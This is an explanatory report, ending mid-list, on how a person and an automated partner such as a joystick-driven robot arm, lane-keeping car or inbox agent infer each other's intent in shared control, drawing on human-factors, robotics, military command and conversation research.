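# How a person and an automated assistant come to understand each other's intent in shared control

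## Shared control and its two partners

In shared control, the inputs of a person and an automated partner jointly determine what a system does. The automated partner may be a robot, a vehicle function or software. Both partners work on the same task at the same time, so the result is often one that neither would have produced alone. For example, a driver shares control with a car that nudges the steering wheel to bring the car back towards the middle of the lane. A wheelchair user shares control with a chair that steers round a door frame while the user keeps heading for the door. Much of the literature uses the term "shared autonomy" instead.

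The arrangement works only if each partner can find out what the other is trying to do, and the controls carry little of that information. For example, a person who cannot pick things up by hand might use a joystick to steer a robot arm toward a tissue that is close to a cup. The machine can locate both objects and could finish either grasp more neatly than anyone could with a joystick. But it has to tell which one the person wants, and for most of the way the same push on the joystick moves the arm toward both.

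### Sharing, supervising and trading

The person could also get the tissue under direct, supervisory or traded control. Under direct control, the arm makes exactly the movements that the joystick commands, so the person has to handle even the fiddly last few centimetres, and the machine doesn't need to estimate the goal. Under supervisory control, the person sets the goal by selecting the tissue on a screen, then watches with a finger near the stop button while the arm fetches it. Under traded control, the two take turns. The person drives the arm to the table, then presses a button and lets go while the machine performs the grasp. Under shared control, the person's hand stays on the joystick throughout, and the machine adjusts each movement towards the object that it estimates to be the goal.

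In their 1978 work on undersea robots, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank distinguished sharing, in which person and computer are active at the same time, from trading, in which they are active at different times. Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018) start from that distinction in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* but define shared control much more strictly. Their definition requires human and robot to interact within one ongoing cycle of perceiving and acting, on a task that either could do alone under ideal circumstances. It excludes traded control, as well as simple warnings and decision aids, which inform the person but never act on the system. It also excludes stability systems that correct a vehicle faster than any human could.

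The "either could do it alone" condition fits assistive devices poorly, since a person who needs a robot arm often cannot fetch the tissue without one. Abbink and colleagues still include prostheses, exoskeletons and intelligent wheelchairs. A looser definition, which requires only that both inputs shape the outcome at the same time, avoids the problem and loses little.

*Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear* (Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of two people carrying a table to examine how direct an influence must be to count as shared control. The two carriers share control of the table. If a plain wagon replaces one of them, it takes some of the weight but controls nothing. If the wagon has sensors and steers around obstacles, person and machine share control again. A bystander who calls out "turn around" also affects where the table goes, but engineers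 mostly reserve the term "shared control" for physical control, and Flemisch and colleagues ask anyone who uses it more broadly to say so. They treat shared control as cooperation on moment-to-moment movement, and note that partners can also cooperate on the next manoeuvre or the whole plan.

Aviation is the best-known use of traded control. Abbink and colleagues list the problems that researchers have found there and in similar settings for decades: operators rely too much on the automation, lose skills, lose track of the situation and have difficulty when authority switches. Trading still makes sense where the person gets enough warning to take over and respond. Sharing should help most where conditions change too fast for that, because the person is already involved. But Abbink and colleagues concede that solid evidence for this is lacking, because researchers, themselves included, have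 usually compared shared control with manual control rather than with trading.

### Where the terms come from

Remote handling predates these terms. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, dates the first modern manipulators to about 1945, when Goertz, at Argonne National Laboratory, built mechanical linkages that let an operator outside a sealed cell handle radioactive material inside it. Electric and hydraulic drives and closed-circuit television then allowed the operator to sit any distance away, but distance introduced a delay. By 1965 laboratory experiments had shown how much a time lag hampers manual steering, and the same problem arose on a real mission with the lunar lander Surveyor. Supervisory control, which William Ferrell and Sheridan introduced in 1967, makes the lag less harmful because a machine that can reach some goals by itself needs only occasional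 instructions.

The term "shared control" appeared in the early 1970s. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, trace it to the development of an "autonomous control subsystem" at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. These first systems observed the operator's inputs, inferred the desired task and acted on the inference, which is still the basic method of most assistive arms.

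*A Computer-Based Learning System for Remote Manipulator Control* (Freedy, Hull and colleagues, 1971) describes how such a subsystem learned. At first the operator had total control of the manipulator, and the computer only recorded the operator's actions in relation to the surroundings and the arm's movements. From these observations it built a decision rule based on conditional probability. The computer gradually took over more of the decisions, until the operator only started actions and blocked them. In a pilot experiment, the computer made most of the decisions after a relatively short training period and guided the arm satisfactorily through a series of tasks. This shows little more than that the approach is feasible. An operator who only starts and blocks actions is also close to being a supervisor, and early writers classified both shared and traded control as forms of supervisory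 control.

Space missions were a large part of the motive for shared control. In *Learning control systems using computer with application to remote manipulation*, Freedy, Weltman and Lyman (1972) name three problems for the operator of a distant arm: missing sensory feedback, too much to control at once, and delayed signals. Only the delay depends on the long distances of a space mission. A wheelchair user operating a six-jointed robotic arm with a joystick has too much to control at once even when the arm is half a metre away.

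"Shared autonomy" entered robotics nearly twenty years after "shared control". An early example was ROTEX, an early-1990s experiment by the German aerospace centre DLR, in which the robot handled the fine, sensor-based adjustments in tasks such as turning a shaft. Early work of this kind used the two terms interchangeably. Some later writers have tried to distinguish them, for example by reserving "shared control" for systems in which the person sets the level of autonomy by hand and "shared autonomy" for systems that adjust it automatically. Hagenow and colleagues expect both terms to survive and treat them as synonyms.

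Research on shared control grew mainly after 2000. Abbink and colleagues searched the engineering library IEEE Xplore for "shared control" and found 348 publications from 1966 to 1999 and 2,078 from 2000 to 2016.

### The research field

Human-automation teaming research studies how people and automated systems divide a shared task, how each learns what the other is doing, and what happens when their cooperation fails. Shared control is the part of the field in which both partners act on the same system at once.

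Research on shared control draws on several disciplines. Most of what researchers know about operators under automation comes from human factors, the study of how people perform with equipment, and much of it was learned in cockpits. Robotics and control engineering provide the machines and the mathematics for combining the person's input with the assistant's. In *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025) emphasise that neuroscience also matters for devices that run on muscle or brain signals. Psychologists study joint action between people, philosophers have asked what a joint activity requires of its participants, and researchers in human-computer interaction study the software.

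The disciplines sometimes use the same word to mean different things. "Intent" can mean a muscle signal to an engineer who builds prostheses and a reason for acting to a philosopher.

### Three parts of a shared-control system

Losey, McDonald and colleagues, in *A Review of Intent Detection, Arbitration, and Communication Aspects of Shared Control* (2018), describe shared control systems as having three parts. Intent detection gives the machine some knowledge of what the person plans to do. Arbitration is the rule that sets how much each partner's input counts at a given moment. Through communication, which they also call feedback, the machine informs the person about the state of the task, the surroundings and, where appropriate, what it proposes to do.

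To detect a user's intent, a designer has to choose what to treat as the intent, what to measure, and how to infer the intent from the measurement. Sensors often don't measure the intent directly. For instance, one intelligent walking frame has force sensors in its two handles, and its software uses the measured forces to compute the path the user is about to take.

Losey and colleagues depict arbitration, the division of control between person and robot, as a knob that turns from the person towards the robot. The designer can also split the job, so that the person positions the gripper while the machine sets its angle. Pairs of people also divide tasks, without being told to. Losey and colleagues describe an experiment in which Reed and Peshkin had two people turn one crank to a target. The partners could not see each other and communicated only through the forces they felt. The pairs finished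 faster than people working alone, and the partners fell into different roles, with one driving the movement and the other resisting it. Other studies found that partners swap such roles during a task. Losey and colleagues conclude that a machine's share of control should also be able to change during a task, but that for safety the person must keep the final say when the two conflict.

They developed the scheme for people and robots in contact, whether physically, through an object or through a remote-control link, and they claim it fits many but not all such applications. Cars and robot arms are well within its scope.

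A car's lane-keeping assistance has to distinguish only two intents, staying in the lane and leaving it. It infers which one the driver has from the force on the steering wheel and from the indicator, which is the clearer sign. Arbitration has two main designs. In haptic shared control, a motor applies force to the steering wheel while the driver holds it, and the two forces together turn it. In input mixing, the computer blends its steering command with the driver's after the driver has turned the wheel.

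The choice between these designs also determines how the car communicates with the driver. Diagrams in *Designing and Evaluating Shared Control Systems*, a 2015 tutorial from the engineering society IEEE SMC, show the driver of an input-mixing car relying on visual feedback that takes more than 200 milliseconds. With haptic control, the driver also feels the guiding force in the hands. Abbink and colleagues make it a design rule that each partner should directly perceive how the other is altering its intent, without waiting for the vehicle's response.

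The user of the joystick-driven arm has more possible intents, potentially one for every object within reach. Farhadi and colleagues describe methods that keep a probability for each possible goal and update it with every new observation of the user. In one system they list, by Jain and Argall, users operated a six-jointed arm with a joystick or a sip-and-puff device, which is controlled by breath. Arbitration depended on confidence, so the machine contributed more when the estimate of the user's goal was more certain. Communication is easy to neglect in such a system. Unless the designer adds a light, a sound or a vibration, the user has to infer the machine's goal from the arm's movement alone, for example by working out from a drift to the left that it is now heading for the cup.

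The idea of shared control applies less easily to a software agent in a person's inbox. Such an agent might label messages, archive some and draft replies while the user reads and answers mail in the same mailbox. It infers the user's intent from written instructions and from what the user opens, deletes or rewrites. Arbitration takes the form of permissions. For example, the agent may archive a newsletter without asking, but a reply goes out only when the user clicks "send". The agent communicates with the user through its drafts, notifications and a log of past actions.

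The inbox has no equivalent of a force on a steering wheel, so the user learns what the agent has done by reading about it, possibly hours later. If the user leaves an instruction and goes out for the afternoon, the arrangement is supervisory control, regardless of what the vendor calls it. Applying the idea of shared control to an inbox is therefore the kind of extension that Flemisch and colleagues want people to declare. This report makes that extension because the problem of reading intent is almost the same. For example, a user who archives three newsletters unread may never want to see another, or may just be busy that morning.

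### The tissue and the cup in symbols

A few symbols make the arm's problem exact.

- The state, *s*, is everything about the situation that matters to the task at a given moment. Here it is the position of the gripper, the tissue and the cup.
- The human input, *h*, is what the person does to the controls: the direction and strength of the push on the joystick.
- The machine action, *a*, is the movement that the automated partner contributes.
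- The goal, *g*, is what the person is trying to bring about. The machine chooses among the members of a goal set, *G*, which here contains only the tissue and the cup.
- The belief, *b*, is the set of probabilities that the machine assigns to those goals, so that *b*(tissue) is the probability that the person wants the tissue.

Arbitration combines *h* and *a* into the single command that the motors receive.

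Suppose the machine starts with no evidence either way, so *b*(tissue) and *b*(cup) are both 0.5. The person pushes the stick forward, but both objects lie ahead, so this *h* fits either goal and the belief hardly changes. The machine can still help with an *a* that suits both goals, such as keeping the gripper clear of the table edge. As the gripper gets closer, the directions to the two objects diverge. A push slightly toward the tissue is now better evidence, so *b*(tissue) might rise to 0.8, giving the machine some reason to line up the gripper for the tissue rather than the cup.

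The person knows the goal *g* throughout but cannot see the machine's belief *b*, and may not realise that a slightly careless push has just counted as evidence for the cup. Because the probabilities must add up to one across the goal set, the machine will divide its belief between fetching the tissue and fetching the cup even if the person wants to move the cup aside to make room for a book.

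## What counts as intent, and when understanding is mutual

"Intent" covers several things that a machine can get right or wrong separately, and writers on the subject do not all mean the same one. For example, a robot arm that fetches a cup when its user wanted the cup moved out of the way has identified the right object but misunderstood what the user wanted done with it.

### One request at five levels

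Suppose the arm also accepts speech. Its user has a tablet to swallow and says, "Bring me the cup." That request has five levels:

- The *command* is the instruction itself, here four words. With a joystick it would be a push on the stick.
- The *immediate goal* is the result that the command asks for: the cup within the user's reach.
- The *plan* is the series of steps that leads there, such as going round the book, gripping the handle and setting the cup down on the tray.
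- The *preferences* rank the acceptable ways of doing it. This user would rather wait than mop up a spill, and does not want water anywhere near the laptop.
- The *purpose* is the reason for wanting the cup at all, which is to wash down the tablet.

An arm that delivers the cup empty has carried out the command and reached the immediate goal, but the user still can't take the tablet. If it delivers a full cup by swinging it over the laptop, it serves the purpose but ignores a preference. Sometimes the machine can serve the purpose only by departing from the command, for example by bringing a bottle of water because the cup is empty. This is risky because the user may have asked for the empty cup knowing that a carer is there with a jug to fill it.

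Intent includes a person's goal, preferences and purpose. A command is evidence of intent and a plan is one way to fulfil it, so either can change while the intent stays the same. Holder (2017), in *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*, also separates intent from plan, because intent leaves people free to choose another way to reach the result. Holder's working definition of intent covers what the human wants the robot to do and, in some circumstances, the robot's ability to infer the human's purpose and act accordingly. That ability is better treated separately from intent, because a person has an intent whether or not a machine can infer it.

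### What people say and what they assume

A user's command leaves out much of what the user wants. Holder, writing for the US Army Research Laboratory, adopts a distinction between explicit and implicit intent from a 2001 review by Bryant and colleagues for Canada's defence department. *Explicit intent* is what people state, for instance in orders and standard procedures. *Implicit intent* is the expectations, beliefs and values that people bring from personal, military and cultural experience and usually assume others share. For example, a user tells the arm which object to bring without adding that it shouldn't take the object out of a visitor's hand.

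Bryant and colleagues argue that partners who share less implicit intent have to state more to work together equally well. They had in mind joint military teams, whose members have less background in common. Robots are the extreme case. Holder expected them to use little implicit knowledge in the near term, so someone would have to write down what the robots needed as rules, such as always giving priority to casualties. Writing these rules could take enough work to cancel the benefit of having the robot.

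Holder also asked how much of a soldier's background a machine could learn by reading about military life instead of living it. Language models have since learned from text many of the expectations that most people share. But the arm can't learn from such reading what this particular user takes for granted, such as that "the cup" always means the blue one with the wide handle. People have the same trouble with each other. In a field experiment that Holder describes, army officers disagreed about what "delay" meant in an order.

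### What to do and how to do it

Holder lists seven types of intent-based behaviour, roughly in order of how much interpretation and background knowledge the robot needs:

1. **Basic commands.** "Go to waypoint 1 and watch." The robot settles only details such as the exact path.
2. **Ambiguous references.** "Go behind the parked car." The robot has to work out which car, and behind it from whose point of view.
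3. **Performance conditions.** "Go there undetected." The robot has to turn an abstract condition into behaviour, such as keeping close to buildings.
4. **Determining the task.** "Search the buildings in this area for threats." The robot decides what counts as a threat and where to look.
5. **Adapting the task.** The robot notices that the situation has changed and breaks off, perhaps to recover a casualty that nobody told it about.
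6. **Several people.** The robot takes input from different team members and decides whose request comes first.
7. **Little human input.** The robot has an end state or a role and decides which tasks would serve it.

Holder thinks only types 4 and up test whether a robot can act on intent, because in the lower types the soldier still says exactly what to do and leaves open only how. The order is loose because, as Holder acknowledges, type 6 adds people more than it adds understanding. The list also assumes that nobody steers the robot continuously, so it fits supervisory control better than shared control. Someone steering a robot arm with a joystick gives a stream of type 1 commands, and the arm may need type 4 reasoning to infer the goal behind them.

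*Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams* (Schneider, 2020), a dissertation at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, focuses instead on how operators intend to do a task. Schneider found plenty of research on what operators intend to do, but remarkably little on how. *Operationalized intent* consists of a ranked hierarchy of quality goals, which describe how the team should perform, and a list of constraints on the work. For the arm, the ranking might put avoiding spills above speed and speed above quiet, with "never over the laptop" as a constraint. If the doorbell rings, speed may move to the top while the immediate goal stays the same.

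This suits systems with many small automated partners. The pilot and sensor operator of a Reaper drone work with an autopilot, a route planner, a sensor tracker and a health monitor, among others. A single ranking could guide all of these automated partners. Schneider also criticized "associate systems", earlier assistants that infer an operator's goals from data about the user and the machine. Their designers built in certain methods for reaching each goal and so assumed that the operator wanted to use those methods.

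By Holder's standard, most of operationalized intent belongs at type 3, just below where true intent begins. But even a robot that reached type 4 could pick the right building and then search it in a way the soldier would never have accepted. A machine needs to know both the purpose of a request, such as that the cup is for a tablet, and which qualities matter most to the person, such as that the laptop matters more than speed, because it can't infer one from the other.

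The Joint Control Framework of Lundberg and Johansson can hold both in one scheme. It has six levels, which researchers have used to model what a "synthetic wingman", an unmanned aircraft flying alongside a fighter pilot, would need to know about that pilot:

- how the pilot frames the situation, for instance as a reconnaissance mission in a country between peace and war
- the effects that the pilot wants: achieving the mission, safety, and security against hostile action
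- the values and constraints that the pilot weighs, such as efficiency, workload and the rules of engagement
- general courses of action, including plans, procedures and fallbacks
- control activities such as flying, navigating and communicating
- the physical objects involved, from the aircraft to the data link

The upper levels supply reasons for the lower ones. Seven Swedish experts, four of them fighter pilots, discussed an imagined mission around 2040 in which the data link to the wingman fails. If the link could not be restored, four would carry on as long as the wingman kept to its search plan. Two specialists in unmanned aircraft wanted the wingman to abort and come down at a designated airfield or crash zone, to protect people on the ground. One fighter pilot, worried about the information on board, would abort and possibly have the wingman destroyed. Seven people are too few to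 show how common each view is. But they all considered the same mission, so a wingman given only the mission goal could not have determined which response its pilot wanted, and with the link down it would have had no way to check with the pilot.

### Four combinations

The person also has to understand how the machine has interpreted the request. Let *ĝ* be the machine's estimate, the member of the goal set to which it currently assigns the highest probability. The estimate is right if *ĝ* = *g*, and the person may or may not know what it is, whether or not it is right. Understanding is mutual when the estimate is right and the person knows what it is.

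Suppose that the user of the arm wants the tissue.

| | The user knows the estimate | The user does not know the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Right: the arm lines up for the tissue** | The user can ease off and let the arm finish. | The help is correct, but the user may keep correcting it or brace for a mistake. |
| **Wrong: the arm lines up for the cup** | The user can steer away or press stop while the error is still cheap. | Nothing prompts either partner to change course until the gripper is close to the cup. |

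A user who doesn't know the machine's estimate of their goal will probably keep a hand on the stick and watch. A false belief about the estimate is worse because the user acts on it. For example, a user who wants the tissue may wrongly think the arm is heading for the cup and push it away from the tissue. The machine treats that push as evidence, which can make a correct estimate wrong. The user may also let go of the stick, wrongly thinking the arm is heading for the tissue.

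Success rates don't fully capture mutual understanding, because a grasp of the tissue counts as a success whether the user relaxed halfway or fought the arm all the way. The machine's estimate also leaves out the machine's confidence. The estimate is the tissue whether *b*(tissue) is 0.55 or 0.95, but at 0.55 one careless push could change it. The definition applies to one level of intent at a time, so the partners may understand each other perfectly about the tissue while the user doesn't know that the machine ranks speed above avoiding a spill.

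### Each knows that the other knows

Mutual understanding in this sense is sometimes not enough. Suppose the arm hands its user a mug of hot tea. The arm's estimate is right, and the user knows the mug is coming. The arm still should not let go until it has detected that the user is ready. The user also needs some sign that the arm has detected this, and will otherwise hesitate or tug at the mug.

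*K*ₚ means "the person knows that", and *K*ₘ means "the machine has correctly registered that". Mutual understanding is then *K*ₚ(*ĝ* = *g*). The next levels are *K*ₘ*K*ₚ(*ĝ* = *g*), *K*ₚ*K*ₘ*K*ₚ(*ĝ* = *g*), and so on. If every statement in this infinite series is true, philosophers call it common knowledge.

*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) shows what goes wrong when one person knows another's intent but the two haven't confirmed it with each other. Its example is adapted from the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque. Bob wants to follow Alice's car home from a party because he doesn't know the way. If a third person tells Alice this, she may know Bob's intent, but Bob can't be sure that she has agreed. When she turns down several side streets, he may conclude that she is lost and drive off, and she then circles back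 to look for him. If he takes a wrong turn, she may conclude that he now knows the way and let him go on alone. If they had spoken directly beforehand, they would have avoided both mistakes.

In Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan's account of conversation, which Holder summarises, people look for evidence of understanding that is sufficient for current purposes. A nod, a relevant next remark or a repetition of what the other person said may be enough, so people can hand over a mug without working through an endless series of "I know that you know". Klein and colleagues point out that the standard varies. People chatting settle for sustained attention, while people drafting a contract test each other's understanding much harder. By the same reasoning, the arm needs less evidence when handling a tissue than when handling hot tea.

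The partners rely on their *common ground*, which is the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share and can count on each other to share. For Klein and colleagues, it has three sources. Partners bring some of it with them, such as the user's knowledge that the arm always approaches from the right. Some comes from what has happened so far, such as the user's rejection of the cup a minute ago. The rest comes from the current scene, in which the gripper is visibly above the tissue box. Mutual understanding of the goal is part of common ground. *Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance* (McDermott, Walker and colleagues, 2017), which turns the research literature into design requirements for military systems, explicitly includes shared intentions in it.

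Partners can have common ground without knowing all the same things. Klein and colleagues describe common ground as a process of communicating, testing, updating and repairing, and think that different viewpoints can improve the work because the partners have to reconcile them. *Machine and Network Elements of Team Decision Making*, a chapter from the US National Academies, reports a related criticism of the idea that teams think through a shared mental model. The criticism is that each member of a large, dispersed team sees only part of the situation, so what matters is how the members interact. This fits a person and a robot arm rather well, since the person knows the purpose of the movement and the arm's controller has the joint angles.

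Timothy Koschmann and Curtis LeBaron, whose work Holder also covers, raise a more basic objection. In the operating-theatre talk they studied, more than two people were often speaking, an acknowledgement might come three turns late, and it was unclear what it acknowledged. They concluded that common ground is a mental abstraction that isn't really available to anyone. If they are right, a designer can't measure it directly. The four combinations are easier to test, because an experimenter can read the estimate from the software and ask the person what they think it is.

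Mutual understanding also requires less than a shared intention. The philosopher Michael Bratman's 1993 article "Shared Intention" gives three conditions for two people to share an intention to do something: each intends that they do it, each intends that they do it because of both their intentions and through plans that mesh, and all this is common knowledge between them. If one person intends to paint the house red all over and the other blue all over, they both intend to paint it together, but their plans don't mesh. Mutual understanding concerns only knowledge. A driver and a speed limiter can "understand" each other completely, in the sense that the limiter registers the pressed pedal and the driver knows that it has, even while the driver tries to speed up and the limiter prevents it.

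### Why each partner needs the other's intent

Billings wrote *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991) for NASA after a number of accidents involving the interaction between crews and their automation. Billings starts from the axiom that pilots bear the responsibility for the flight and must therefore be in command. To command, the pilot must be involved, and to be involved, the pilot must be informed. Because the automation can fail, the pilot must be able to monitor it, which is possible only if it behaves predictably. People fail as well, so the automation should also monitor the pilot. Billings derives a last principle from this: "Each element of the system must have knowledge of the others' intent."

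A monitor needs to know the pilot's intent because, as Billings notes, a pilot who has decided to do nothing looks just like one who has forgotten to do something. In normal flight, crews communicate their intent by filing a flight plan and loading it into the flight computer, and controllers communicate theirs by granting a clearance. Emergencies disrupt this exchange. In a study that Billings cites, the handling of in-flight emergencies led to another problem in about a third of cases. Billings thinks communicating intent would probably have prevented some of these problems, but admits that the data aren't enough to tell.

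Klein and colleagues use examples from relay races, road traffic and football coaching to describe joint activity, in which the parties intend to work together and the work of each depends on the work of the other. The parties must be able to predict each other's actions (interpredictability). They also need enough common ground to understand short or ambiguous signals, as when one relay runner calls "stick" and the next reaches back for the baton. Finally, they must be able to redirect each other when conditions or priorities change (directability). All three requirements depend on the *Basic Compact*, a usually unspoken agreement to coordinate. Under it, the parties must relax some of their own short-term goals, repair misunderstandings and give warning before they drop out. Alice keeps to the compact when she slows down and passes up a complicated short cut.

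Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. The best action for each partner depends on what the other does.
2. Each partner therefore has to predict the other's actions reasonably well.
3. When conditions change, past behaviour is a poor guide, and a partner can predict new actions only from what the other is trying to achieve.
4. Each partner should catch the other's mistakes, and can tell a mistake from a deliberate departure only by knowing what the other meant to do.
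5. Intent changes during the task, so the partners must be able to redirect each other and keep their common ground up to date.
6. Therefore each partner needs current knowledge of the other's intent.

The Basic Compact isn't in the list because it addresses why partners can count on getting this knowledge, not whether they need it.

Power steering is a good test of the argument. The driver and the steering motor act on the same wheels at the same moment, and neither would do as well alone. The motor has no goal set and no belief. It adds force in whichever direction the driver turns, and drivers have relied on it for decades without wondering what it is trying to do. The argument fails at premise 3. A fixed rule makes the motor predictable, so the driver needs to know only the rule. The motor needs no information about the driver's intent because it gives the same help whatever the destination.

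Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, make the similar point that people may not need to treat a machine as a social partner if they can predict its actions precisely, as with systems that automatically stabilise a vehicle. In the tissue example's symbols, the machine needs information about *g* only when the best *a* differs from one goal to another. Lane-keeping assistance acts on the same steering wheel as the power steering, but a nudge towards the middle of the lane helps a driver who is drifting and hinders one who is changing lanes. The robot arm starts to need information about the goal partway through a reach, when the directions to the tissue and the cup diverge.

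Learning a partner's intent and keeping track of it also takes effort. Klein and colleagues call the burden that signalling, checking and repairing put on the participants *coordination costs*. Poorly timed signals can do harm. For example, air traffic controllers have asked pilots for information in the middle of a checklist, and the pilots have then left out critical steps. Some teams deliberately simplify their plans because they know they could not coordinate anything more complex.

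Designers can make the same choice. A wheelchair that only slows down in front of obstacles can work without information about where its user is going, unless the user wants to approach an obstacle, such as a table. Billings's principle, stated without exception, therefore needs a condition: a partner needs to know the other's intent only when the best action depends on it and a wrong guess would be worse than the effort of finding out.

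### Can a machine be a teammate?

"Human-autonomy teaming" has become a common name for the field, but not everyone accepts what it implies. Lyons and colleagues defend the idea by comparing two machines on which a pilot's life depends. A pilot sets an autopilot much as one selects a floor in a lift, but would recoil from flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted wingman. The pilot can check the autopilot's rigid behaviour, but has to believe that the drone will help when needed and detect the same threats. They argue that people respond to such situations with social habits that evolved for cooperation, and that a machine that engages those habits can work more fluently with people.

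Some of the evidence that Lyons and colleagues cite is less specific than their conclusion. In one experiment, people were twice as likely to comply with a route planner's proposal to redirect a drone when they could see the reasons for it. But compliance is not the same as good judgement, since a person who sees a bad reason ought to refuse. A tool can also display reasons. Lyons and colleagues also note that social appeal and autonomy are separate. Paro, a robot baby seal, may draw strong social responses with no autonomy, while a warehouse cart can plan its own work and draw none. So whether a machine feels like a companion is weak evidence of how well it coordinates.

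By contrast, Billings treats automation as a tool or resource for pilots, who remain responsible for the flight. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, in *Human-Centered AI* (2022), objects to the teammate metaphor because it blurs that responsibility and leads designers to imitate people when they could build better tools. The Basic Compact also gives reason to doubt the metaphor, because it requires each party to commit itself and to put some of its own goals second. A robot arm has no goals of its own, and nobody can hold it to a promise.

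Whether a machine can have intent depends on how strictly intent is defined. Bratman describes an intention as a commitment that persists and shapes later choices. A flight computer that holds a target altitude and selects its actions accordingly meets a minimal version of this definition. Under Daniel Dennett's even more permissive "intentional stance," people treat something as having beliefs and goals because doing so helps them predict it. A critic can reply that the computer holds its target only because someone entered it, and that it can neither reconsider the target nor be held responsible for it. Lyons and colleagues concede that machines are algorithmic and that the line between automation and autonomy depends on the person observing the machine.

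Billings's principle requires only the thin version. The pilot has to know which target the automation is pursuing and what it will do next, whether the automation is called a tool or a teammate. The label has more effect on what people expect. Someone who thinks of the arm as a teammate may count on a warning before it gives up, as they would from a human partner. The label is misleading unless the arm's designers built in such a warning.

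### Whether the machine needs a theory of mind

A theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and goals to others and to explain their behaviour by them. Holder reviewed work on it but left it out, judging it unnecessary to model mental states in this form when humans and robots are on the same side, can question each other and expect truthful answers, and the robot is there to carry out tasks. Programmers could write the useful parts, such as seeing a scene from the soldier's position, into the robot's reasoning rules. To help the human work out what the robot intends, Holder preferred to make the robot more transparent.

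In much of shared control, a machine seems able to help without representing what its user believes. An arm can estimate that its user wants the tissue, for example, without any model of the user's beliefs. But a user may let go of the control stick because they wrongly believe the arm is heading for the tissue. To recognise that mistake, the arm would have to represent what the user thinks its estimate is, which takes a limited form of theory of mind. Often the arm can instead announce its goal before every grasp and pause long enough for the user to object. However, users who already know the goal then have to hear it forty times a day.

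## Stating a goal and asking about it

A person can spare the machine a lot of guessing by stating the goal. But people leave much of their intent implicit, so it matters how they word a request, how both partners check that it was understood, and when the machine asks about what they left unsaid. Armies have long experience with how to word a goal, because a commander is often out of reach when a plan fails.

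### Orders that leave room for initiative

A US Army operation order includes a short written statement called the *commander's intent*, which gives the purpose of the operation, the key tasks and the conditions that would count as success. An officer whose assigned task has become impossible can then choose another action that serves the same purpose. The military calls this "disciplined initiative", and Holder thinks soldiers will probably expect it from any robot that truly acts on intent. A good statement guides decisions without ruling out sensible ones, and few officers find it easy to write one. The psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 statements, which ran from 21 to 484 words and often departed from the army's guidance.

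The field experiment in which officers disagreed about the word "delay" tested these statements. Shattuck, who published it in 2000, worked with four active-duty battalions. Each battalion commander wrote an order for the defence of a sector, including a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then wrote their own orders based on that order and presented them to the battalion commander.

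Two situation reports followed. In one, events had blocked the company's task, but the battalion's larger aim was still achievable. In the other, the company had finished its task easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders described what they would expect each company to do, and later judged the company commanders' actual decisions.

Sixteen company commanders, with two reports each, made 32 decisions in total. The battalion commanders accepted 17 as matching their intent, but six of those were poor matches, leaving 11 good ones, or about a third of the 32. In three of the six, the company commander had misread the situation and chosen the right action by luck. In the other three, the action differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander felt the company commander was thinking along the right lines.

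Everyone in the experiment had an intent statement, so it can't show how much the statements helped. But the battalion commanders knew that the research was about intent and had a week to prepare their orders, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the low score. The company commanders had served under them for between one week and 21 months, and the length of service made no significant difference. Sixteen officers are too few to rule out a modest benefit from familiarity. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a partner will pick up someone's intent just by spending time with them.

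Part of the problem was how the company commanders used the statement. Those who matched their superior's intent explicitly referred to the statement, and most of the others did not. Some kept to their assigned task even when a nearby event threatened the larger goal. A few would not act without more information. A robot could fail in the same way if it stored a mission's purpose but planned only from the task list.

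The wording of a goal also matters. In *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007) compared two kinds of statement in a simulated law-enforcement task. One kind prescribed the commander's preferred actions, and the other gave values for choosing between actions, such as how much weight to put on risk or cost. They measured agreement as the correlation between the subordinates' and the commander's rankings of possible courses of action. When the mission changed unexpectedly, the statements of values produced more agreement.

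For example, telling the robot arm to "take the cup round the left of the laptop" is no use once a visitor has put a bag there, but "keep water away from the laptop, and don't hurry" still rules out most of the bad routes. This supports Schneider's idea of giving automated partners a ranking of quality goals, although the subordinates in the experiment were people. An arm can use a priority only if its software can estimate which routes risk a spill. Otherwise, the user is better off naming the route.

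### Checking that the message got across

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, use *grounding* to mean the process by which partners add something to their common ground. In the first phase, the speaker presents an utterance, and in the second, the listener accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. Until the second phase is complete, the speaker has uttered words but has not yet asked or told the listener anything.

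At the end of the first phase, the listener may be in any of four states:

- The listener did not notice that the speaker said anything.
- The listener noticed, but did not hear the words correctly.
- The listener heard the words, but did not understand what the speaker meant.
- The listener understood.

If a robot arm stays still after its user says "Bring me the cup", the user can't tell whether the microphone missed the request or the software has identified the right cup and is still computing a path. Holder cites a review of spoken dialogue systems in which users were often confused, and performed worse, when the system gave no clear acknowledgement.

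Clark and Brennan argue that people want positive evidence of understanding, not just the absence of a complaint. When exact content matters, people tend to repeat what they heard. In one set of British calls to directory enquiries, customers repeated the telephone number more than 70 percent of the time. Repetition works for a number because there is nothing to interpret. If a robotic arm repeated "Bring me the cup", it would show only that it had heard the words correctly.

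A *backbrief* tests for the fourth. The receiver of an order restates it in their own words, or presents the plan made from it, and the sender listens for mistakes. The arm's version might be "I'll fill the blue cup and bring it round the laptop", which exposes three assumptions that the user can reject.

Shattuck's experiment also shows a limit of backbriefs. His company commanders had all briefed their orders back, but about two-thirds of their later decisions were still not good matches. A backbrief covers the plan, while the situation reports tested what the officers would do once the plan no longer applied. Holder lists two other army methods that come closer to testing that: pointed questions, such as "When will you move your troops?", and table-top exercises in which a team works through "what if" cases. For the arm, one useful "what if" would be what to do if the cup is cracked.

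All this checking takes effort, and Clark and Brennan break the effort down into eleven costs:

- The speaker pays to formulate the message and to produce it. Speaking is usually quicker than typing.
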